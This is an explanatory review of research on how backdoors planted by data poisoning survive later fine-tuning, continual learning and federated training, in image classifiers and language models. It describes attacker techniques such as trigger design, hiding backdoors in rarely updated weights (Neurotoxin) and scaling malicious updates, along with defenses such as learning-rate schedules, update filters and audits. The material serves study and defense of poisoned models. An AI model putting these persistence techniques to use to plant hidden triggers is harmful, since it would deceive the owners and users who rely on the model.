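# Backdoor persistence in continually and incrementally trained models

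## Backdoors, forgetting and continual learning

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden rule in a trained neural network that makes it produce an output an attacker chose when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the network works as its owner expects, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. The trigger may be a small patch in the corner of a photograph, a physical object in the scene, or a rare word in a sentence.

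Owners of deployed models change them by adding classes, or by fine-tuning them (training them further, usually briefly and on less data) because conditions have shifted or they want the model for a new purpose. Most early research on backdoors assumed instead that a model stays fixed once training ends. Research on backdoor persistence studies what happens to a backdoor during the later training. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (Li, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) studies image classifiers whose owners fine-tune them at intervals, and *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies language models. The effect on the backdoor is harder to determine when the owner uses a method designed to stop the model from forgetting, since such a method might keep the backdoor along with the model's skills.

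### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

Suppose a company trains a classifier to tell cats from dogs, using 10,000 labelled photographs, half of each. An attacker paints a black square of 4 × 4 pixels into the bottom right corner of 500 dog pictures and changes their labels to "cat". Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels. In the 500 altered pictures, everything except the patch points to "dog", so the easiest way to lower the loss is to treat the patch as strong evidence of "cat". For the other 9,500, the usual features of cats and dogs are enough to predict the label. The finished model labels normal photographs correctly but labels any dog with the patch as a cat. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (Guo, Kumar and Tourani, 2024) used a patch of this kind on 5% of the samples in one task.

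Li and colleagues write the attacker's effect on training as a mixture of two losses:

$$L_{mix}(\theta) = \alpha L_p(\theta) + (1-\alpha) L_{clean}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is all the network's weights, $L_{clean}$ is the loss on clean samples, and $L_p$ is the loss on triggered inputs with the attacker's label treated as correct. The poison ratio $\alpha$ is the share of training samples that the attacker has altered.

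An attacker wants both a high attack success rate (ASR) and high clean accuracy. ASR is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output, and clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs that it gets right.

The 500 pictures are 5% of the cat-and-dog data, but if four more batches of the same size follow, they are only 1% of everything the model trains on. *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger* (Umer and Polikar, 2022), for example, gives its 1% figure as a share of a single task's data. Ordinary errors also count toward ASR. A classifier with no backdoor that mistakes 15% of dogs for cats will have an ASR of roughly 15% on dogs with a patch, so in a two-class problem, a low ASR after several updates may reflect only these errors.

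### Why a backdoor might fade

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier learned behaviour when a network trains on something new. Training on a new task moves the weights towards values that lower the new loss, usually away from those that suited the old task. In the 1980s Geoffrey Hinton and co-workers speculated that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts how Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen disproved this in 1989 by showing that even a little training on new data wiped out most of what simple networks had learned. Roger Ratcliff confirmed the result a year later. The same network can learn both tasks if their samples arrive mixed together, so the forgetting is not caused by a lack of capacity.

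*Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) shows how severe forgetting can be. A network was trained on handwritten digits two at a time, with no protection against forgetting, and then tested on telling all ten apart. It scored 19.9%, about what a network would get if it recognised only the last two digits. Training on all ten at once gave 98.2%.

Backdoors seem especially prone to this kind of forgetting. Once the attacker is gone, every later round of training is a clean update, one whose data contain no trigger. No sample reinforces the link between the patch and "cat", so training on the new data can change the weights behind it. New photographs often reinforce ordinary skills because they share edges, textures and shapes with old ones, but they don't reinforce the response to the trigger. Experiments with plain fine-tuning do find that simple backdoors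 fade.

However, while clean data do not reward the backdoor, they do not directly penalise it either, because the model never sees a patched dog labelled "dog". If the backdoor depends on weights that later training barely changes, it could last a long time. Its persistence therefore depends on which weights change and by how much, which methods against forgetting try to control.

### Three settings for learning in steps

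Continual learning means training on a sequence of tasks or data batches with methods that limit forgetting. For example, researchers often take CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and split its 50,000 training images into five tasks of two classes each, such as cat and dog, then airplane and car. The model trains on one task at a time. Van de Ven and co-authors define three continual learning settings by what the model has to do at test time.

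In task-incremental learning, the model receives each test photograph with an identifier for the pair it comes from. It only has to choose between cat and dog, and it can keep a separate output layer, or head, for each pair.

In domain-incremental learning, the model is not told which task it faces and does not need to know, because the possible answers are the same for every task. With the five pairs, the model must answer "first of its pair" or "second of its pair" for any photograph, which is rather artificial. A more natural case would be recognising the same objects indoors and later outdoors.

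Class-incremental learning is the most demanding of the three settings. The model must choose among all the classes it has seen so far, which number ten by the end. It must therefore distinguish a cat from an airplane even if the two never appeared together in training. For input $x$, task $c$ and within-task label $y$, the three settings require the functions $f(x, c) = y$, $f(x) = y$ and $f(x) = (c, y)$.

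The setting also affects what can happen to a backdoor. With separate heads and no replay of old data, the cat-and-dog head is not trained after the first task, and only the shared layers beneath it change. With a single ten-way output, plain training tends to push the model towards the newest classes, so a trigger for "cat" may fail because the model no longer predicts "cat" for any input. In the domain-incremental setting, the labels keep the same positions across tasks, so a rule such as "patch means second of the pair" applies to every task, including tasks whose data the attacker never touched.

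### Methods against forgetting

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is the classic regularization method, meaning one that adds a penalty for changing what the network has already learned. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced it at DeepMind. During the new task the network minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_{new}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

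Here $L_{new}$ is the loss on the new task alone, $\theta_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, and $\theta_i^*$ is its value when the old task ended. The Fisher importance $F_i$ estimates how much the old loss would rise if that weight changed. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one, and with $\lambda = 0$ the formula reduces to plain fine-tuning.

The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, pulling it back towards $\theta_i^*$ with a force of $\lambda F_i(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)$. With $\lambda = 1$, a weight that has moved by 0.5 adds 1.25 to the loss if $F_i = 10$, but only 0.0125 if $F_i = 0.1$. The network therefore learns the new task mostly with weights that mattered little to the old task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tried penalising every weight equally, which reduced forgetting but left the network too little freedom to learn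 the second task properly.

$F_i$ is the squared derivative of a label's log-probability with respect to weight $i$, averaged over the old task's inputs and over the possible labels, with each label weighted by the probability that the old model gives it. Much published software takes shortcuts in this calculation. van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five versions and found that the best $\lambda$ can differ between them by orders of magnitude, so two backdoor experiments that report the same $\lambda$ may have applied very different amounts of protection. On the five CIFAR-10 pairs, in the task-incremental setting, EWC with an exact calculation reached 84.9% accuracy, against 69.5% for plain training. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, a replication with the same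 title as the original paper, likewise found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting, though it made learning new tasks slightly harder.

Both $\theta_i^*$ and $F_i$ describe the model as it stood after the old task. If that model had a backdoor, the EWC penalty pulls the weights toward their backdoored values, which is why researchers ask whether EWC also preserves the backdoor.

Synaptic intelligence (SI) uses the same kind of penalty with a different measure of importance. At each training step, it multiplies the change in a weight by the negative of the loss gradient for that weight, which approximates how much the change lowered the loss. It adds up these products over the task, then divides the sum by the square of the weight's net change plus a small constant. SI does this during training, so it needs no extra pass over the old data.

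Learning without forgetting (LwF) penalises changes in a model's outputs, not its weights. Before training on a new task, the owner saves a copy of the model. Each new training image goes through both the copy and the model being trained, and the loss rises when their probabilities for the old classes diverge. Researchers call this distillation. LwF needs no stored data because it compares the two models on the new images. Those images carry no trigger, so LwF never compares how the models respond to one.

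Replay mixes old examples into new training. In experience replay, the owner keeps a small buffer of old examples (100 images per class in the experiments of van de Ven and co-authors) and adds the loss on a random draw from it to the loss on the new data. If the buffer holds poisoned images, replay trains the backdoor again. In the cat-and-dog example, 500 of the 5,500 images labelled "cat" carry the patch, so a random buffer of 100 "cats" would contain about nine of them. Later rounds would then include poisoned images even if every new image were clean.

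Averaged gradient episodic memory (A-GEM) uses the same buffer to constrain updates. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on the new data and $r$ the gradient on the buffered data. If $g \cdot r$ is negative, a step that helps the new task would hurt the old ones, so A-GEM removes the conflicting part by replacing $g$ with $g - \frac{g \cdot r}{r \cdot r}\,r$. Otherwise it leaves $g$ unchanged.

Generative replay trains a second network to imitate the old data instead of storing images, and a saved copy of the classifier labels the imitations. This rehearses a backdoor only if the generator reproduces the trigger, which is doubtful when the trigger is a small patch.

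Van de Ven and co-authors split CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, into ten tasks. The table gives the average final accuracy they measured, in per cent.

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training in sequence | 61 | 18 | 8 |
| EWC | 76 | 22 | 8 |
| SI | 75 | 23 | 8 |
| LwF | 79 | 29 | 26 |
| Experience replay | 76 | 39 | 38 |
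| A-GEM | 73 | 21 | 20 |
| Generative replay | 71 | 21 | 10 |
| All data at once | 79 | 47 | 50 |

EWC and SI do well when the model is told which task an input belongs to, but achieve almost nothing in the class-incremental setting, probably because they preserve old distinctions without giving the model a chance to compare classes from different tasks. Knowing only that a model was trained with a continual-learning method therefore tells backdoor researchers little about how much the model retained. If a backdoor disappears under class-incremental EWC, the model has forgotten nearly everything else too.

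Owners of large language models more often limit which weights can change. One way is to freeze some layers and train the rest. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021, freezes the whole original model and trains a small addition to selected weight matrices. It replaces a matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and an inner width (the rank) of 8, the addition has about 65,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. Any backdoor in $W$ stays there. The addition may cancel the backdoor's effect on the output, but an owner who later removes the addition restores the original model, including the backdoor.

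### Four kinds of attacker

The weakest attacker poisons data once. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter a fraction of the training set, either before initial training or before a single update, but knows nothing about the model's design or weights. Umer and Polikar assume a similar attacker who adds mislabelled samples to one task, which need not be the task the attacker wants to disrupt.

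Another attacker poisons repeatedly, for example through a website that the model's owner collects training data from every month. A high ASR after ten months does not show that the backdoor persists, because the attacker keeps adding poisoned data. Li and colleagues therefore measure persistence only from when the poisoning stops.

Cui and colleagues study an attacker who trains a model privately and releases it on a public repository. The attacker controls all training before release, including the design of the trigger, but nothing afterwards. Users then fine-tune the model on their own clean data for tasks the attacker cannot foresee.

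The last kind of attacker tampers with the training process. Guo and colleagues describe two versions of this attack. In the first, the attacker inserts altered code for calculating the loss into a shared software library and never sees the victim's data. The altered code runs on every task, so the later updates are not clean. In the second, the attacker controls all the training on one task but none of the training on the others, which makes it a much stricter test of persistence.

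An attack by someone who designed the whole model may last even if an attack that uses a few mislabelled photographs does not, and the two results would not contradict each other.

### Measuring survival

Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor with an ASR of 100%, and three clean updates bring it down to 80%, 55% and 40%.

The persistence ratio, used by Cui and colleagues, is the ASR after later updates divided by the ASR when the attacker implanted the backdoor. For the invented backdoor, it is 0.80 after one update, 0.55 after two and 0.40 after three. Li and colleagues use γ-survivability, the number of clean updates during which the ASR stays above a threshold γ. At their threshold of 0.5, the invented backdoor has a survivability of 2, because its ASR is 55% after two updates and 40% after three. With γ at 0.75, the survivability would be 1. With γ at 0.3, it would be at least 3, because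 the series ends before the ASR falls below the threshold.

The persistence ratio can make a weak attack look strong. Cui and colleagues tested BadEdit, which writes a backdoor directly into a model's weights, on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The backdoor worked on 53% of triggered inputs at the start and on 52% after two rounds of fine-tuning, so its persistence ratio was 98% even though it failed almost half the time. Survivability has a different weakness, in that an "update" has no standard size. In Li and colleagues' main experiments, an update is a short round of training on images rotated by four degrees or shifted slightly in hue, while in Cui and colleagues' work one round may take a model from judging film reviews to writing code and solving mathematics problems.

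## Ordinary updates: fine-tuning on drifting data and federated training

Many owners update a model by training it on new data, without any method to prevent forgetting. A backdoor has the least protection under these updates, so its lifetime is a baseline for judging continual-learning methods. Researchers have measured this lifetime in classifiers fine-tuned as data drifts and in federated learning, where many participants keep improving one shared model.

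### Classifiers that follow drifting data

Li and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained an initial model on half of the training images and used the other half for 15 updates. Before each update they rotated the digits by a further 4 degrees, reaching 60 degrees by the last update, or shifted the hue of the CIFAR-10 photographs by a further fiftieth of the colour wheel. These changes imitate a camera that has slipped out of position or whose sensor is ageing. Without updates, the model's accuracy fell from 99% to 46% on the digits and from 92% to 74% on the photographs, so an owner would have good reason to keep training.

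Most experiments used ResNet-9, a small image classifier, and two larger networks showed the same trends. The researchers tried three attacks. BadNets adds a small patch to the picture, Blend mixes a faint pattern into all of it, and WaNet warps it so slightly that people hardly notice. In each case the attacker altered 10% of either the initial training set or the data for the first update. Fourteen clean updates followed, so the highest possible survivability was 14. Each result is an average over five models.

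The attack success rate (ASR) of all three backdoors fell over the clean updates on both collections, while clean accuracy stayed level. Earlier studies found that fine-tuning does not reliably remove a backdoor from a model that otherwise stays fixed. These findings are compatible because one gentle round of training on familiar data probably moves the weights much less than 14 rounds on changing data.

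### A theorem about fading

Li and colleagues also proved, for a simplified case, that clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor. Let $\theta_0^*$ be the weights that minimise the clean loss, and $\theta_{mix}$ the weights that minimise the mixture of clean and poisoned losses. Their Lemma 4.2 limits the distance between the two:

$$\|\theta_{mix}-\theta_0^*\| \le \frac{\alpha\,\|\nabla L_p(\theta_0^*)\|}{\alpha\sigma_p+(1-\alpha)\sigma_b}$$

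The constants $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_b$ are the minimum curvatures of the poisoned loss and the clean loss, respectively. The term $\|\nabla L_p(\theta_0^*)\|$ is the steepness of the poisoned loss at the clean optimum. It measures how strongly the poisoned samples pull the model away from that optimum. If both curvatures are 1 and the steepness is 2, the limit is 0.1 with 5% poisoned samples and 0.2 with 10%.

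The proof starts at $\theta_0^*$, where the gradient of the clean loss is zero, so the gradient of the mixed loss comes only from the poisoned data. Because the mixed loss is strongly convex, a small gradient there means that its minimum is nearby.

Theorem 4.3 concerns an owner who starts from $\theta_{mix}$ and trains on clean data by stochastic gradient descent, the usual procedure of adjusting the weights after each small batch. With a learning rate (step size) of $1/(\sigma_b t)$ at step $t$, the model comes within a distance $\epsilon$ of the clean optimum after

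$$\frac{\alpha\gamma_p}{\epsilon\,(\alpha\sigma_p+(1-\alpha)\sigma_b)}$$

steps, where $\gamma_p$ limits how quickly the slope of the poisoned loss can change. Getting twice as close takes twice as many steps, and a higher poison ratio also means more steps. A corollary adds that this schedule, with large steps first and smaller ones later, gives the fastest convergence.

Both results assume strong convexity, meaning that each loss is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. Training must then end at the same point wherever it begins, so the backdoor's disappearance follows almost directly from the assumption. But the losses of real neural networks have many low points. At some of them, a model may fit the clean data well and still contain the backdoor, and it could stay there indefinitely.

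The theorem also assumes that the clean data come from the original distribution, so it does not cover drift. It bounds the distance between two sets of weights rather than ASR. It gives a reason to expect the backdoor to fade and to try larger learning rates, but only experiments can show how long a backdoor lasts in a real network.

### What changes the lifetime

At the same poison ratio, backdoors from the initial training usually outlasted those introduced in the first update. Li and colleagues think full training spreads a backdoor more widely through the network. Initial training also involved 40 passes through the poisoned data for the digits and 80 for the photographs, compared with five during an update, so repetition alone might explain part of the gap.

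Larger drift in angle, hue, brightness or saturation made backdoors fade faster. Earlier work on continual learning had found that networks also forget ordinary skills sooner when the new task is less like the old one.

Backdoors lasted longer when their triggers were more visible, whether through a bigger patch, a stronger blend or a stronger warp. WaNet, the least visible attack, disappeared soonest. An attacker therefore has to give up some stealth to make a backdoor last longer.

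Survivability rose with the poison ratio at first, but past a certain point it fell, and it eventually reached zero for every attack on both datasets. The fall was unexpected, because by the theorem more poison should mean a longer recovery. Li and colleagues leave the reason open. Perhaps a model trained mostly on poisoned data learns the clean task badly, so the first clean update starts from a large loss and changes the weights a great deal.

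Poisoning two or five updates instead of one usually lengthened survival after the poisoning stopped, though not for every attack and collection.

### A learning rate that speeds up forgetting

Li and colleagues therefore raised a constant learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5. Survivability fell to zero for all the attacks, but clean accuracy after 15 updates also fell, to 91% on the digits and 60% on the photographs. They then tried a slanted triangular learning rate, a schedule that Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder had used in 2018 to fine-tune language models. The rate rises linearly from zero to a peak, here 0.5, and then falls linearly back to zero. The large steps move the model away from its backdoored weights, and the small steps at the end let it settle into a good solution for the new data.

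With this schedule, survivability was zero in most cases, and it stayed at zero when the attacker had poisoned several updates in a row. Clean accuracy after 15 updates was 99% on the digits and 91% on the photographs. Going through the data 20 times per update instead of five took four times as much computation and helped only a little.

This remedy adds little work, since the owner has to train anyway. However, at a threshold of 50%, a backdoor that still works on 40% of triggered inputs after the first clean update counts as gone. Li and colleagues found that existing detectors have more trouble finding partly faded backdoors. They also tested only two small image collections with artificial drift.

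### Federated learning

In federated learning, a central server coordinates many participants, called clients, who keep their data to themselves. Phone keyboards are the usual example, where each phone learns from what its owner types and the text never leaves the phone. In every round the server sends the current model to a random selection of clients. Each client trains it on local data and returns the change in the weights, and the server adds the average change to the shared model. In the simplest version, with $G$ for the shared model, $L_i$ for the model that client $i$ has trained, and $m$ clients in the round,

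$$G_{new} = G + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(L_i - G)$$

A malicious client can return any change. Once it stops taking part, every later round is a clean update. Unlike the updates of Li and colleagues, these keep the same task, and there may be thousands of them.

When a server averages changes from ten clients, only a tenth of one client's malicious change reaches the shared model, and the next rounds soon erase it. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, described an attack called model replacement, in which the attacker trains a backdoored copy of the shared model and enlarges the change it returns so that the backdoor survives the averaging. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with triggers already in the photographs. The model had to label cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes or stood in front of a striped wall. In a second task, a model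 that predicts the next word in Reddit posts had to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

A single malicious update raised the ASR to almost 100%, after which it declined gradually over the 95 rounds that the researchers followed. On the photographs, the ASR dropped early and then partly recovered. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's small training steps, which produced a backdoored model very close to the existing one. The larger steps of honest clients first moved the shared model out of the small region around that backdoored model, but later training often moved it into another region that also contained the backdoor. A low ASR in one round is therefore weak evidence that a backdoor is permanently gone.

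One condition that made backdoors last longer was a rare trigger. The striped wall worked better than green cars, probably because green cars look more like the honest clients' own pictures. In the word predictor, backdoors faded sooner if the trigger was a common phrase or the ending was an uncommon word, although even a poor choice lasted more than 20 rounds. Word embeddings, the numbers that represent individual words, made up 94% of that model's weights. A client changes only the embeddings of words in its own data, so the weights for a rare phrase can stay unchanged for a long time.

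The other condition was timing. In a 10,000-round run, backdoors from the very early rounds disappeared quickly, while those from after round 1,000 tended to stay. Early in training, all clients push the model towards the same common patterns, and the average change is large. Later, their changes reflect quirks in their local data and mostly cancel out. Li and colleagues likewise found that larger changes in the data and higher learning rates make backdoors fade faster.

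Bagdasaryan and colleagues also had the attacker train with EWC, but this did not help the backdoor last. The honest clients trained without EWC, so the result does not show what happens when an owner applies it in every update.

### Using the weights that honest clients leave alone

If a backdoor fades because honest clients overwrite it, an attacker could try to store it in weights that they rarely change. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, based an attack on this idea. Most of the size of an honest update lies in a small share of the weights. The attacker takes the shared model's last change as a forecast of the next one, notes the set $S$ of weights that changed most, and trains the backdoor into the others. In symbols, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that minimises

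$$L_p(\theta+\delta) \quad \text{subject to } \delta_i = 0 \text{ for every } i \text{ in } S$$

Zhang and colleagues measured lifespan, the number of rounds that the ASR stays above a threshold, normally 50%, after the attacker leaves. It is the federated counterpart of γ-survivability. Their baseline was an ordinary backdoor attack, and the server limited the size of each client's update in all their experiments.

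| Task | Rounds with an attacker | Lifespan, ordinary attack | Lifespan, Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, first set of trigger sentences | 40 | 11 | 67 |
| Reddit, second set | 40 | 17 | 70 |
| Reddit, first set | 80 | 44 | 197 |
| Reddit, one common word as trigger | 80 | 32 | 122 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 116 | 279 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 943 | 1,723 |

Neurotoxin helped most where the ordinary backdoor was weakest, such as when the trigger was a single common word. It added little on GPT-2 or on a collection of film reviews, because ordinary backdoors were already easy to plant there. The long lifespans on CIFAR-100 are also consistent with the rarity explanation. With 100 classes, each honest client has few pictures related to the backdoor, so the client's training seldom disturbs the backdoor.

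Ruling out too many weights shortened the backdoor's lifespan instead. On the second set of Reddit sentences, the backdoor lasted 78 rounds with the ordinary attack but only one round when the attack ruled out the most weights, because the remaining weights could not encode it well.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the curvature of the backdoor's loss, since a backdoor in a flat region should better tolerate changes to the weights. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, the largest curvature was 899 for the ordinary attack and 210 for Neurotoxin. Neurotoxin's lifespan was 405 rounds in that comparison and 279 in their main CIFAR-10 result, so the size of its advantage varied even on the same dataset. Other researchers have since applied Neurotoxin's idea to continual learning by placing backdoors in neurons that change little.

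### Longer lifetimes since 2025

Newer attacks last much longer. *SPA* (2025) describes a backdoor that makes the network represent triggered inputs much like genuine examples of the target class. Honest training strengthens the representation of that class, so it is less likely to undo the backdoor. The attackers were active from round 2,000 to round 2,100, and the ASR then stayed above 90% until the experiment ended about 900 rounds later, so the true lifespan could be much longer. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes an attack that optimises the trigger during training and separates the backdoor from the main task. After the attackers left at round 400, its ASR on CIFAR-10 remained high, while the ASRs of BadNets and Neurotoxin gradually declined.

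A stronger backdoor does not always last longer. *STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) simulated four organisations that jointly train a detector of crimes and accidents in surveillance video. One malicious organisation teaches the detector to treat such events as normal in low light. Like Neurotoxin, the attack uses the weights that change least. When the server used plain averaging to combine the clients' updates, constant poisoning reached a mean peak ASR of 77%, compared with 57% for occasional poisoning. But when the attacker changed the fewest weights, the ASR took 53 rounds to settle below 25% after constant poisoning and 250 rounds after occasional poisoning. Also under plain averaging, the ASR from occasional poisoning stayed above 25% for a mean of 336 rounds.

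That threshold is low, and ordinary errors may account for part of it, since a clean detector also misses some events in the dark. Still, the result resembles Li and colleagues' finding that too much poison shortens a backdoor's survival. In the Reddit experiments with Neurotoxin, however, a longer attack usually made the backdoor last longer. The best amount of poison for persistence seems to depend on the task and on how the attacker spreads the poison over time.

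Backdoor lifetimes are hard to compare between papers, even when the papers use the same measure. *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark for networks in which clients exchange models directly with their neighbours, also uses lifespan and limits the attack to a fixed window. In *SoK*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) reviewed 19 studies of attacks by several cooperating clients and found that 12 reported no period in which only honest clients took part, so those 12 did not measure persistence.

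Some of the other studies do report substantial persistence. The FCBA attack still had an ASR of 99.5% on MNIST, 79.5% on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on traffic signs after 120 clean rounds. The SATA attack had an ASR of 86.7% after 100 clean rounds, though this was the best of three runs. None of these studies compared its attack with Neurotoxin under the same schedule.

Lian and colleagues also tested the popular explanation that backdoors last longer when attackers split the trigger, as in a distributed backdoor attack, where each malicious client trains on one piece. Earlier papers that credited the splitting had compared several attackers who each had a piece with one attacker who had the whole trigger, so the number of attackers changed as well.

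In a partial reproduction of the original experiment on CIFAR-10, four attackers who each used one piece of the trigger had an ASR 8.5 percentage points higher after 100 clean rounds than one attacker who sent one malicious update. Four attackers who each used the whole trigger had an ASR 22.8 points higher than that single attacker, and one attacker who sent four malicious updates came within 6.1 points of those four. Most of the extra persistence therefore came from the number of malicious updates. In other experiments, splitting the trigger did help, but only when the pieces were far apart in the image.

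Their adaptation of Neurotoxin did no better than a plain attack by one client. They warn that their version may have been less well tuned than the original, but Neurotoxin's advantage is still less certain than the 2022 results alone suggest.

### How defenders have responded

Servers can limit the size of each client's update (clipping) and add random noise to the average. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that clipping and noise strong enough to stop their attack also greatly reduced accuracy on the main task. Milder noise shortens a backdoor's life but doesn't prevent the backdoor. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, it cut the lifespan of the ordinary Reddit backdoor from 17 rounds to 13 and of Neurotoxin from 70 to 41. Neurotoxin lost more because noise affects all weights equally, including those that honest clients leave alone.

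Filters compare the clients' updates and reject or weaken suspicious ones. Lian and colleagues tested three filters, Multi-Krum, FLAME and FLTrust, against four attackers with a whole trigger. On CIFAR-10, the filters kept the ASR between 9% and 28% at the end of the attack, compared with 71% under mild clipping and noise. On two simpler datasets, the ASR stayed below 3%. *FedSurrogate* (2026) proposes keeping a suspicious client in the round but replacing the most affected layers of its model with those of a similar, trusted client.

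All these filters require the server to inspect individual updates. Many federated systems prevent this with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server, because individual updates can leak private data. Filtering therefore conflicts with protecting privacy, one of the main reasons for using federated learning.

Clients can also fine-tune the model they receive. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) considers a malicious server that plants advertisements in a question-answering language model. A few steps of training on a client's own clean data gradually suppressed the backdoor. The paper attributes this to the trigger, which depended on the question's meaning rather than on a rare word, so ordinary questions could affect the backdoor. Fine-tuning is less dependable against other triggers. When Lian and colleagues fine-tuned CIFAR-10 models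 on 100 clean images, the backdoors remained.

Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, treat fading itself as a defence. In their setting the owner hands each training step to one outside trainer, chosen at random, so there is no averaging. They calibrated a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10 and found that two malicious steps were enough to plant it and that its ASR stayed above 50% for 27 honest steps. Their model assumes that any malicious step during this time restores the backdoor completely. If $q$ is the chance that a step is honest, $p = 1-q$, and the backdoor lasts for $\pi$ honest steps, the expected number of steps until it fades is

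$$\frac{1-q^{\pi+1}}{p\,q^{\pi+1}}$$

With $\pi = 27$, this is about 33 steps if 1% of trainers are malicious and about 181 steps if 10% are. If half are malicious, it is more than 500 million steps, because a run of 28 honest steps almost never occurs.

In the experiment with 100 trainers, half of them malicious, the ASR ended at 99.5% when honest training was the only defense, as this calculation would suggest. The researchers then simulated an owner who audits 10% of the steps, detects 90% of the malicious steps audited, and reduces the chance that a caught trainer is chosen again. The ASR fell to 7.2%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 80% and computation rose by roughly 3%. The audits gradually excluded the attackers, which left enough consecutive honest steps for the backdoor to fade. This works only if the attackers do not know when training will end, since two malicious steps just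 before release would leave no time for fading.

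## Poisoned samples in a sequence of tasks

A continual learner's tasks often come from different suppliers. An attacker who controls the data for one task might affect earlier or later tasks, even if their data are clean. Researchers at Rowan University first tested this in 2020 on a network that used EWC. Later studies covered more methods and longer sequences.

### False memories

Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020), in *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*, trained a small network on five tasks in a row. They wanted it to fail on Task 1 but did not alter that task's data. Instead, in some of the later tasks, they added a grey square of 3 × 3 pixels to the lower right corner of 1% of the training images and gave those images a wrong label. The tagged images affected only the part of the EWC loss that measures errors on the new task, not the penalty for changing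 important weights.

After training, the network still recognised ordinary Task 1 images but often misclassified them when they carried the square, even though no Task 1 image used in training had carried it. Umer and colleagues call this a false memory, after psychology experiments in which misleading information distorts people's memory of an event. They also call it forgetting, which is less apt because the network could still recognise Task 1 images without the square.

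They used two versions of the MNIST digits, both in the task-incremental setting. In permuted MNIST, every task contains all ten digits, but each task after the first shuffles the pixels in its own fixed way. They labelled all tagged images "0". In split MNIST, each task contains a pair of digits, and they labelled tagged images of the second digit as the first, so a tagged 3 got the label "2".

A sustained attack poisoned Tasks 2 to 5, a short-term attack poisoned Tasks 4 and 5, and an acute attack poisoned only Task 5. The table shows the final percentage accuracy on Task 1 when either none or half of the test images had the square.

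| Attack | Permuted, none | Permuted, half | Split, none | Split, half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained | 98.0 | 68.6 | 98.6 | 76.1 |
| Short-term | 98.0 | 90.4 | 98.3 | 76.0 |
| Acute | 98.1 | 91.4 | 96.4 | 75.1 |

Only half the images had the square, so the 29-point loss in the sustained attack on permuted MNIST means that the square caused the model to misclassify about 59% of the images that had it. In the acute attack, the figure was about 13%.

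On split MNIST, the schedule made little difference, and the acute attack left the lowest accuracy despite using the least poison. Umer and colleagues think the labels are the reason. The square appears with four wrong labels (2, 4, 6 and 8) in the sustained attack but only with 8 in the acute attack. A network should learn a link to one label more firmly than a link spread over four, and with four labels it would rely more on the digit itself.

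Their own figures suggest a simpler explanation. After the acute attack, the network was already about two points worse on Task 1 images without the square. Adding the square to half of them lowered accuracy by another 21 points, slightly less than the 22.5 points in the sustained attack, so the trigger was no stronger in the acute attack. All three attacks may also have been near their maximum effect. If the triggered images included both digits, a trigger that always produced the same answer would spoil only about half of them, and these attacks spoiled 42% to 45%.

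Umer and colleagues conclude that EWC prevents the model from forgetting the misinformation, as it does with everything else the model learns. The experiments do not show this, because the penalty could protect the backdoor only during a later task, and all three schedules poison the last task, with the test immediately after. In the acute attack, EWC even works against the attacker, since its penalty pulls the weights towards values learned from four clean tasks.

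The sustained attack on permuted MNIST weakly suggests retention. Poisoning Tasks 2 and 3 in addition to the last two tasks raised the loss from 8 points to 29. The early poison may have lasted, or the network may have learned the trigger more thoroughly from the repetition.

### Invisible triggers and generative replay

Umer and Polikar (2021), in *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models*, replaced the square with a frame too faint for people to see. They also moved to the domain- and class-incremental settings and attacked two more methods, synaptic intelligence (SI) and generative replay. As in the sustained attack, they poisoned 1% of every task except the first.

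Generative replay gives the model some built-in protection, because the synthetic images keep training it to label clean Task 1 images correctly. Umer and Polikar therefore assumed an attacker who has some Task 1 images, tags them and hides them in the data for later tasks. The original Task 1 data still stays clean, but the attacker needs access to more than one task.

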